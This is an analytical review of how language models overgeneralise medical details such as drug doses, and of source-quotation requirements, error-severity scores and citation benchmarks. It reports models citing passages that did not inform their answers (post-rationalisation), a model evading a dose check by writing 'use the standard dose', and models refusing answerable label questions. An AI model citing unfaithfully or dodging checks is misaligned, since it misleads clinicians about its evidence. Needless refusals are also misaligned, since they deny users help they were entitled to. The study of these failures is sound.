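*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than no advice. The review also states that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or lower, so the figure probably refers to odds.

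The same review finds that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings are worrying for overgeneralised details because a reader has to suspect that a case is unusual to check, for example, its dosing interval, and a fluent explanation of the ordinary rule may remove that suspicion.

Less experienced readers also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased.

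One trial in ordinary practice found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This suggests that the experiments may exaggerate how readily physicians adopt AI advice at work, but the comparison doesn't measure whether they would catch a wrong detail.

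These studies also mix many kinds of error, so they don't show whether overgeneralised details are especially hard to notice. An experiment could test this by giving pharmacists the same answer with one of two wrong doses, either the usual dose or an equally harmful but unusual one. If they caught the unusual dose more often, the likely reason would be that the usual dose looked familiar.

### Counting errors or weighing them

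An error rate counts a wrong dosing interval the same whether it kills the patient or makes no difference. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases in which a language model had recommended a form of breathing support. They found incorrect or missing information in 11. They judged harm unlikely in seven of these cases, moderately likely in three and highly likely in one. The possible harm was severe or fatal in two of the 11, and there was none in four.

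A model that makes only three such errors looks better on a simple count than one that makes more, even if all three could be fatal. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, therefore include a severity scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). Physicians used it to mark errors in models' answers about published patient cases.

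Physicians' time is expensive, so Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a score that software can calculate. It looks for words and phrases that could lead to harm if someone acted on them, such as instructions to stop a drug, doses, advice about emergency care and names of high-risk medicines. For an answer x, the score is

RSHS(x) = Σ w × n ÷ (1 + log(1 + length of x))

The sum covers all the phrases on the list. For each phrase, n shows whether it appears in the answer, and w is a weight Doshi chose by hand for the phrase's potential harm. Dividing by a logarithm keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they are long.

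Doshi tested the score on three small FLAN-T5 models, using 200 invented patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31.0% of its answers and advice about urgency in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2.0% for the middle-sized model. Differences like these matter to a developer, and a count of factual errors would not reveal them. None of the three models stated a dose, so the test provides no evidence about dosing errors.

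Doshi makes clear that the score does not measure whether an answer is correct. Suppose that a dosing schedule has a weight of 2 and a high-risk drug a weight of 1. "Take methotrexate once a day" and "take methotrexate once a week" would both score 3 ÷ (1 + log 11) ≈ 0.88 if each were ten tokens long. If the weekly answer also included a warning against daily use (adding a weight of 2 and bringing the length to 20 tokens), its score would rise to about 1.24, and it would be rated the riskiest of the three answers although it is the safest.

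Doshi adds a measure of how closely an answer relates to the question, to find risky off-topic answers. An overgeneralised dose would probably pass this check easily, because it is the kind of detail the patient asked for.

Severity may be more useful for setting the threshold t. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern high-risk drugs, and 20 of these are exceptions. With t = 0.99 for those 100 and 0.9 for the rest, the model with 95% confidence would decline all 100, avoiding 20 dangerous errors but giving up 80 correct answers. The software would only have to recognise the names of the drugs, not the exceptions. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the problem, the use and the user. A hospital with a single use in mind could set them more easily.

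### What developers measure

Developers have started to report more than accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, uses a *net score*. A correct answer counts 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined one 0. This equals a penalty with t = 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. That threshold is low for a question about a drug dose, but the score is an improvement on tests with no penalty for wrong guesses.

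The table shows these measures for three imaginary models answering the same 1,000 questions. The second model makes all 50 of its mistakes on ordinary questions.

| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Net score | Score at t = 0.9 | Exceptions right | Exceptions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule to everything | 95% | 900 | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| Knows the exceptions but makes 50 scattered mistakes | 95% | 900 | 500 | 50 | 0 |
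| Applies the rule but declines the exceptions | 95% | 950 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike plain accuracy, the net score rewards the model that declines the exceptions. But the model that gets every exception wrong and the one that gets them all right have the same number of right and wrong answers overall, so neither the net score nor any other total over all questions can separate them, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

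Some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, report calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% confidence and have no calibration error. The model that applies the rule to everything would also have none, but its 95% confidence would make it far more likely to mislead someone.

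Independent testers publish separate figures for false answers. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 57% on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy yet. When the model lacked the answer, it gave a false one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate covers the remaining 43% of questions, almost 39% of all its answers were false. The figure is second-hand and OpenAI has since replaced the model, but it shows that a record accuracy score can leave out a high rate of false answers.

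Even with a low rate of false answers, developers could not tell from that rate whether the remaining errors were scattered or concentrated among exceptions. They could find out by labelling the exceptions in a test, pairing each with an ordinary case and reporting the two groups separately. In the table above, the first model would score 0 out of 50 on the exceptions and the second would score 50 out of 50.

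## Requiring a source passage for each specific claim

A source passage is evidence from outside the model, whereas confidence scores and repeated answers come from the same model that made the mistake. Requiring one means that an answer may include a specific detail only if a passage states that detail under the same conditions.

### Five steps

The procedure below combines parts of several published methods. Software can carry it out, and so can a patient human reader.

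1. Split the answer into claims that each make sense alone.
2. Mark every attribute: numbers, units, intervals, populations, dates and names.
3. For each attribute, find a passage that states it.
4. Compare the passage's conditions with those in the question, and search the source for exceptions that cover this case.
5. If the passage supports the claim, keep it. If not, state the claim more generally or abstain.

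Many chatbots already cite sources, but they rarely give a passage for each specific claim. A link to a document leaves the reader to find the relevant line. A citation after a paragraph narrows the search, but the source may support only three of the paragraph's five claims. Showing a passage for each claim lets the reader compare details directly, such as the dose in the answer and the dose in the source.

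Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) that citations usually lead to whole web pages, papers or guideline sections, and that readers often take the presence of a citation as proof. Perplexity cited real and relevant sources even for antibiotic doses that didn't match the literature.

### The dose of enoxaparin

Suppose an adult weighing 80 kg has a deep vein thrombosis, with no clot in the lungs, and is well enough to be treated at home. The patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, is only 22 mL/min. A model recommends enoxaparin, a blood thinner that patients inject under the skin, at 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, or 80 mg twice a day.

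The current American label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), contains the exact words "1 mg/kg every 12 hours" for adults with this kind of clot. A program that checks only whether the source states the dose would accept the answer. But a table in the next section gives a different interval for patients with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min.

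| | The patient | Usual-dose passage | Kidney table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Deep vein thrombosis, no clot in the lungs | Same | Same |
| Setting | Home | Home | Home |
| Creatinine clearance | 22 mL/min | Not mentioned | Below 30 mL/min |
| Dose | – | 1 mg/kg | 1 mg/kg |
| Interval | – | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Daily total at 80 kg | – | 160 mg | 80 mg |

The model's answer doubles the daily amount of a drug whose main danger is bleeding. Matching the number "1 mg/kg" can't reveal the error, because the number is the same in both passages. Matching the interval as well doesn't help, because the usual-dose passage contains both the number and the interval.

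The checker can reject the answer by comparing the conditions, but has to start from the patient rather than the passage. The usual-dose passage mentions neither kidney function nor the table, and the patient meets every condition it states, so a literal reader would conclude that it applies. The passage is a general statement with an exception elsewhere, like "birds can fly". The checker therefore has to take each fact about the patient that might change the dose and look for it in the source. A search for kidney function leads to the table, where the more specific entry overrides the general statement.

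Rejecting every passage that omits a fact about the patient would rule out some correct doses. The usual-dose passage doesn't mention the kidneys, but its dose is correct for a patient with a creatinine clearance of 60 mL/min. Below the table, Sanofi-Aventis recommends no dose change between 30 and 80 mL/min, only frequent checks for bleeding. A patient at 31 mL/min gets twice the daily dose of a patient at 29, so someone has to check the estimate of kidney function as well as the passage.

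Even the right passage is easy to quote incompletely. A usable quotation needs both the patient's row in the table, which gives the disease, the setting and the dose, and the caption, which gives the 30 mL/min limit. Software that cuts the label into short pieces could separate the two and leave a once-daily dose without the limit.

Exceptions can also overlap. For patients aged 75 or over with a certain severe type of heart attack, the label recommends 0.75 mg/kg every 12 hours. If the patient also has a creatinine clearance below 30, the dose is 1 mg/kg once a day. A passage can therefore match the patient's drug, disease and age and still give the wrong dose.

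Cross-references do not reliably lead to these exceptions. The label's section on older patients recommends no dose adjustment for other uses of the drug "unless kidney function is impaired", but the reference that follows points to the usual adult doses instead of the kidney table.

### Keep, generalise or abstain

A system that has found the table can correct the answer to 80 mg once a day. If the question doesn't mention kidney function, the system can't choose an interval, but it can still give the dose of 1 mg/kg, which is the same for both groups, and explain that the interval depends on creatinine clearance.

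It could also give a vaguer answer, such as "between 1 and 2 mg/kg a day". That range is true because it covers every schedule in the label for treating these clots, but it is too imprecise to write a prescription from.

Leaving out a condition makes a claim more likely to be wrong, whereas making a detail vaguer makes it less likely. Suppose a source gives a dose of 1 mg/kg every 12 hours for patients without severe kidney disease. Shortening this to "The dose is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours" makes a broader claim, because it now includes patients with severe kidney disease. The research summaries that dropped the limits of a finding broadened their claims in the same way.

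*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method for making attributes vaguer. The system splits a long answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less and less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and drops the claim if none does.

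Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to "24 July 1897" as the aviator Amelia Earhart's date of birth, 80% to "July 1897" and 95% to "1897". With a confidence threshold of 85%, the model would give only the year.

Goren and colleagues compared their method with deleting uncertain claims, using five models and two collections of long factual answers. They plotted the share of false claims against the share of information kept. Their method did up to 35.61% better than deletion on a measure combining the two.

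The method doesn't use source passages, though, so a model that is 95% confident in the usual dose of enoxaparin would keep that dose for the patient with failing kidneys. A passage requirement could use the same series of versions but choose the most specific one that a passage supports.

### How splitting removes conditions

The first step looks harmless, but it can destroy the information that the fourth step needs. Suppose that an answer reads: "For a patient with a thrombosis and a creatinine clearance of 22 mL/min, the dose is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours." A program might split it into three claims:

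- The patient has a thrombosis.
- The patient's creatinine clearance is 22 mL/min.
- The dose is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours.

The first two agree with the question and the third agrees with the label. All three pass, although the original sentence is wrong.

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found this fault in FActScore, a popular method that its developers had tested on biographies. A sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" has no conditions, but medical advice has many. One of their examples advised that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore split this into separate claims that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and that doctors may recommend a specialist. The first two claims state the condition as fact, and the third omits it.

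MedScore introduces a method of the same name, which gives a language model each sentence with its surrounding text. The prompt describes the common faults and includes eight worked examples. The paper compares the method with FActScore and VeriScore, a stricter method, on 300 replies to medical questions, which a language model had written by expanding doctors' answers from Reddit. Two annotators then judged every claim from three of the replies.

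| Method | Claims per reply | Replies with no claims | Valid claims, three replies | Claims missing a condition or qualifier, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 | 17 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 | 4 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

VeriScore made the fewest mistakes, mainly because it extracted very few claims. It found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 replies, and a claim that isn't extracted is never matched to a source passage. MedScore found three times as many valid claims, so it is the better starting point here. But three replies are a very small sample, the researchers had developed MedScore on the same collection, and about one claim in ten still lacked a condition or qualifier.

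Dropping a condition from a claim also makes an error harder to catch later. Huang and colleagues report that overly general claims tend to resemble many documents in a medical library, so the model that checks them often marks them as true.

Two other methods try to prevent this loss. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, a 2025 paper on splitting text into claims, requires that a reader can understand each claim alone and that the claim means the same alone as in context. The third item in the enoxaparin list fails the second requirement. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model restores missing context and works out how the parts of a sentence relate before splitting it. The model can also abstain at this first step by returning "Cannot be decontextualized".

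Another option is to split a claim to find evidence, then judge the claim as a whole. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models break a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and find evidence for each part. Judging the parts separately lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points compared with asking for a verdict directly. Checking the evidence against the whole claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

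This would catch a date from one event attached to another event's name, but probably not the enoxaparin error. Dey and Collomosse use the term *undercutter* for evidence that supports a claim by itself but fails because of missing conditions or context elsewhere. They don't expect their method to solve this problem. The usual-dose passage is an example, because even a perfect comparison with the whole claim won't find a table that nobody has retrieved.

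### When to attach the passage

A system can choose its passages before it writes, quote them as it writes, or look for them afterwards.

| Design | What software can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quote first, then answer | Every quotation comes from the source | The system picks the wrong passage, or the answer goes beyond it |
| Quote while writing | Every quotation that passes a text comparison is in the source | The quotation fits the claim but not the patient |
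| Check afterwards | Every extracted claim goes through a search | The search finds only confirming passages, or the splitter misses a claim |

Quoting first is useful because it gives the model the conditions on a dose before it states one. If software copies the passages directly from the source, the quotations can't contain invented words. But if the system selects only the usual-dose passage, the answer will match the source and still give the wrong dose. The model may also add details from memory when it turns the quotations into prose.

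Zhang and colleagues tested the second design with 14 models. Each model read sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, then answered in short sentences and attached a quotation and a section number to each clinical claim. Because the model writes the claim first, it may state a dose that didn't come from the guidelines and then choose a quotation to justify it.

Software can check such a quotation by searching the named section for the same string of characters. Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations that differed slightly in formatting or were shortened with an ellipsis. But an ellipsis can change the meaning. For example, the label's sentence on hospital treatment of clots offers 1 mg/kg every 12 hours or 1.5 mg/kg once a day. Someone could shorten it to "The recommended dose of enoxaparin sodium is 1 mg/kg … once a day". Every word is in the source in the right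 order, but the original sentence doesn't recommend that dose.

String comparison cannot establish that a quotation supports a claim, so Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as a judge. Most of the 14 models copied accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose. The researchers call this an *unsupported addition*. *Scope inflation*, such as extending a statement about patients with diabetes to all patients, is closer to overgeneralisation.

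Their judge received only the question, the claim and the quotations. In the enoxaparin case, such a judge would have the creatinine clearance of 22 but not the kidney table. It might have learned the exception in training, but then the check would again depend on a model's memory. Giving the judge the whole dosing section would be safer.

Checking afterwards works on any finished answer, including one written by a person. But searching for the claim's own wording tends to find passages that agree with it. For example, a search for "enoxaparin 1 mg/kg every 12 hours" leads to the usual-dose passage. A search for "enoxaparin, thrombosis, creatinine clearance 22" is more likely to find the table, so the checker should search for the patient's conditions as well as the answer.

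In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, mostly using a model with 8 billion parameters. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, their most elaborate method for citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but only 27% for coverage. The corresponding method for citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and 74% for coverage. Across all their tests, human reviewers found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing.

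The FEVER figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines correctness as a combination of precision and recall, and a correctness score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%. Recall and coverage have almost the same definition, so the researchers must have calculated them differently. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for high-stakes uses and during writing where precision is critical, but a drug dose meets both conditions.

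Developers can combine the designs, for example by quoting first and then running a separate search for exceptions. No combination can guarantee that the source is right. A quotation from an outdated guideline passes every text comparison, and careful experts disagreed with a standard reference work about the antibiotic doses.

### What the requirement costs

Checking each claim takes time. MedScore extracted an average of 13.6 claims per reply and retrieved five passages for each claim, which comes to an average of 68 passages per reply. If a judge rated every claim three times and took the majority verdict, as Zhang and colleagues' judge did, it would make about 41 judgements per reply. Software can run many of these checks at once, but a clinician has to read the quotations one at a time.

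The requirement also removes true claims. Huang and colleagues found that the doctors' original answers supported 93% of MedScore's claims, but passages from a medical library supported only 63%. A system that deleted every claim without library support would cut more than a third of the claims, most of them consistent with what a doctor had written. Some of these cuts would do no harm, because they would remove remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor", which can't be checked against a medical library. But the researchers name missing passages as the main reason the checker rejected true claims.

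For some questions, no source states the answer. For instance, the label doesn't list 80 mg as the dose for an 80 kg patient. This case is easy because the system can quote the dose per kilogram and show the multiplication. A sensible requirement would accept a calculation if every input is supported by a source passage or comes from the patient's record.

The meropenem dose for the ten-kilogram girl on dialysis is a much harder case because it depended heavily on the choice of pharmacokinetic model. Strictly requiring a source passage would make the system abstain on the sort of patient for whom a doctor most wants help. The system could instead quote its inputs, show its working and label the result as an estimate, but a specialist would have to judge whether the method suits the child.

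### Which claims need a passage

These drawbacks are a good reason to require a passage only where a wrong detail could do serious harm. A reply might contain 14 claims, three of which give a dose, an interval and a cut-off for kidney function. If each claim takes three judgements, checking only those three takes nine judgements instead of 42, and a busy reader might look at all three quotations. General explanations, such as what a blood clot is, don't need a passage.

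Software can find many of these claims by looking for digits, units and the names of high-risk drugs. It would miss claims like "with or without food", which contains no number but was the wrong advice for the HIV drug ainovirine. A list of details to check therefore needs to include instructions about food, missed doses and stopping a drug.

If only specific doses need a source passage, a model can also avoid the requirement by writing "use the standard dose", as Claude did for the boy with an ear infection. The sentence passes because it has no number to check, and the reader may then supply the usual dose from memory. When a question asks for a dose and the answer doesn't give one, the system should report that the dose is missing and name the fact about the patient it would need to provide it.

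## Tests of the passage requirement

Researchers have tested parts of this requirement on drug labels, clinical guidelines and web pages. Most recent models can attach a passage to nearly every claim, but the passage often supports only part of the claim, and a model may answer from memory and cite a passage anyway. There seems to be no published test of whether the requirement prevents overgeneralisation.

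### Questions about drug labels

Before approving a generic drug, staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compare it with the original, which involves closely reading long drug labels. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models answer questions about such labels, using more than 17,000 questions on 700 labels.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from randomly chosen parts of each label. FDA assessors commented on 50 of them, and the researchers turned these comments into criteria that a language model applied to the rest. The experts therefore shaped the test but did not check most of it. It has three kinds of question:

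- *One-section questions*, such as the recommended starting dose of the drug Wakix for adults (8.9 mg once daily).
- *Two-section questions*, which need facts from two parts of the label. One asks for the peak blood level after 10 mg of a dextroamphetamine solution "compared to" the strength of the solution, an odd comparison that no doctor is likely to need.
- *Unanswerable questions*, which mention a medical term that appears nowhere in the label. The model should abstain.

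Ten models answered questions from memory, with the whole label, and with only the passages used to write the question. With the whole label, they also had to cite passages from it. Each pair of figures below gives the result for one-section questions first, then for two-section questions. The citation score is 1 if a model cites exactly the passages in the answer key and 0 if it cites none of them. The abstention score, also from 0 to 1, falls if a model answers unanswerable questions or declines answerable ones.

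| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with whole label | Correct with right passages | Citation score | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 0.3% | 50.0% / 25.6% | 77.7% / 66.8% | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% / 39.3% | 52.6% / 42.2% | 79.7% / 68.0% | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 8.7% / 15.0% | 50.3% / 34.1% | 77.6% / 67.6% | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.71 |
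| Qwen3-14B | 19.5% / 38.5% | 51.8% / 41.6% | 79.5% / 78.9% | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.6% / 37.0% | 53.0% / 47.3% | 78.6% / 79.6% | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% / 27.2% | 52.6% / 37.2% | 78.4% / 65.3% | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.9% / 39.3% | 56.2% / 42.7% | 79.4% / 72.8% | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% / 44.2% | 50.7% / 45.6% | 80.6% / 82.2% | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.72 |
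| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% / 51.5% | 54.6% / 46.1% | 81.0% / 80.5% | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% / 45.2% | 54.1% / 41.7% | 81.7% / 80.6% | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.70 |

Xiong and colleagues scored answers and citations separately, so their results don't measure how often a model cited the right passage and still answered wrongly. The closest evidence comes from the setting with only the right passages, where the models still got 18% to 22% of the one-section questions and 18% to 35% of the two-section questions wrong.

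Some of those errors are probably the grader's. A language model graded the answers, and three human annotators checked a small sample. They accepted 12 of 19 one-section answers, but the grader had rejected four of those 12. At that rate, a perfect model would score only 67%. Every model scored higher than that when given the right passages, so the sample can't be typical, but it suggests that the grader was too strict.

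The citation scores are also hard to interpret because labels often state the same fact in several sections. A model loses points for citing a passage other than the expected one, even when a reader could confirm the right dose from it.

When models were given the whole label, many of their failures may have been unnecessary refusals rather than false answers. The leading models declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions but also many answerable ones. GPT-5.2's abstention score of 0.70 implies that nearly half of its refusals were on questions it should have answered. These refusals may be why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did better on two-section questions from memory than when given the label.

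The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle exceptions. None of the published example questions describes a patient whose kidney function or age would change the dose. The unanswerable questions test whether a model notices a missing topic, not a missing condition such as kidney function. Xiong and colleagues also removed tables that they couldn't reliably convert to plain text, which might exclude tables like the one with the enoxaparin dose for kidney disease.

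### Exact quotations from guidelines

The study of clinical guidelines by Zhang and colleagues tests the requirement more closely, because the models had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. The researchers used 222 questions, each written from a particular part of a guideline, so the guideline always contained the answer. The table shows eight of the 14 models and gives each figure as a share of all the claims a model made. For the last column, a language model looked for missing evidence in the sections that the answering model had read.

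| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
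| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 copied text almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Most of the missing evidence was in the sections it had read, so it had usually quoted too little rather than invented something. Longer sentences are harder to support in full, and it wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but its support rate was lower than GPT-5.4's even for sentences of similar length. Instructing the models to quote evidence for every point of a claim helped most of them, though a gap remained.

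Across all 14 models, the judge found 3,145 claims that their quotations did not fully support. The usual cause was an added detail. The judge attributed only 115 of these claims (under 4%) to scope inflation, where a claim covers too broad a group of patients.

This low figure may be too low, because the judge did not have the guideline itself. It would probably miss cases where a model accurately quoted a general rule for a patient who was an exception to it.

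### Audits of medical answers

Other researchers have checked the citations that chatbots give without instructions about quoting. The best-known audit in medicine is SourceCheckup, published in 2025 by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early version, which tested five models on 1,200 questions. The questions came from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum.

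Software split each answer into statements, and GPT-4 compared each statement with the sources the answer cited. A statement passed if at least one source supported it, and an answer passed only if all its statements did. To check the method, physicians reviewed hundreds of statements. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

Up to 30% of the statements from the best system, GPT-4 with web search, were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that the published version covered seven models and found that between 50% and 90% of their answers were not fully supported. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported.

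GPT-4's unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers, such as those to the Reddit questions, where only 30% of answers had full support. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, an answer with five statements would have full support only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of GPT-4's answers had it.

One error in the audit looks much like a lost condition. GPT-4 recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, a device that sends current in one direction. Its source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and need less energy. The source therefore doesn't support the recommendation, though 360 joules may well be right for a monophasic device.

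A newer audit found similar problems in ordinary web searches. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the answers that the Gemini model writes above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which no cited page recommended.

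Of the overviews for high-risk questions, 17.6% cited no sources, compared with 6.4% of those for low-risk questions.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. This may be because a statement can be true without a source, or supported by one but wrong for the patient. But both measurements were automated, and random errors in either would hide a weak relationship.

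A citation can also lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations from three models working on open research questions in biomedicine. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full papers.

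*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. The audits mostly measure the first two, while overgeneralisation concerns the third. This may help explain why OpenEvidence matched the literature on antibiotic doses 94.3% of the time and Perplexity 69.3%, though both cited real, relevant sources.

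### Did the model use the passage?

A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement and *faithful* if the model also relied on that source to produce it. For example, a model may answer from memory that the capital of Germany is Berlin, then cite a document that happens to support the answer. The researchers call this *post-rationalisation*.

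One test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from a cited statement into another passage and ran the model again. When they added the phrase to a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, the model cited that passage in 57% of the cases where the same statement reappeared, compared with 12% for a random passage.

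Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the original article was still available.

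Such switches occurred for 9% to 15% of claims in three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 3% in one based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those that changed in the second answer. They also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, though the study could not reliably detect differences under about seven percentage points.

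Moving a phrase shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this more directly by replacing the value a model had given, such as a name or date, in every passage that contained it. If the model still gave the old value, that value must have come from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, this happened for about 8% to 20% of the claims in the comparison. Of those claims, 89% to 100% still had a citation, even though the cited passage stated something different from the answer.

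A reader would notice this immediately by comparing the answer with the passage, but not from a citation number alone. Checking each attribute against its passage is therefore useful even when a model cites unfaithfully.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal signals from one run to the other. Its decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The signals at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, so the model may choose its citations partly separately from its answers. The researchers studied short factual questions in one small model, and larger ones may work differently.

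If this carries over to drug doses, a model could cite the label just because the name "enoxaparin" appears in both the question and the label, even if it gave the usual dose from memory.

### From GopherCite to current tools

Work on exact quotations goes back at least to 2022, when Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced GopherCite, a model trained to support its answers with quotations. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark in which models cite passages for each sentence and software checks whether the passages support it. Zhang and colleagues list several successors, including LongCite, which cites individual sentences in long documents, and DR Tulu, a research agent that cites short snippets. MedCite and VeriCite apply automatic checks to medical answers. Models no longer need special training to quote, since 11 of the 14 models in the guideline study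 attached exact quotations to at least 90% of their claims when told to.

Wallat and colleagues describe four steps in Cohere's instructions for Command R+. The model predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites the answer with citations. The citations mark particular words in the answer, so a reader can tell which detail each document is meant to support. But the model adds them after it has written the answer, so they may be post-rationalisations.

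With the software that Zhang and colleagues released alongside their guideline study, an interface can link each numbered citation in an answer to an exact quotation. This gives the reader more to check than Google's AI Overviews, which cite whole web pages.

### How to test exceptions

None of these studies compares ordinary cases with exceptions, both with and without a passage requirement. *REFACT* (2026) comes closest, examining whether citing passages during reasoning helps a model follow a text that contradicts what it learned in training. But the contradictions are invented changes to separate facts, not real exceptions to a common rule.

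A direct test could use paired cases based on drug labels, such as patients with a creatinine clearance of 60 or 22 mL/min who need enoxaparin. Each model would answer every question separately in four versions:

| Version | Material | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | Give the dose |
| Label | Whole label, including tables | Give the dose |
| Quotation | Same label | Give the dose and quote a passage for each detail |
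| Quotation and search for exceptions | Same label | Also search for each fact about the patient that might change the dose |

The model has the same label in the second and third versions, so comparing them would show the effect of requiring a quotation. The investigators would count correct answers, abstentions, errors that match the usual dose, and other errors, separately for ordinary patients and exceptions.

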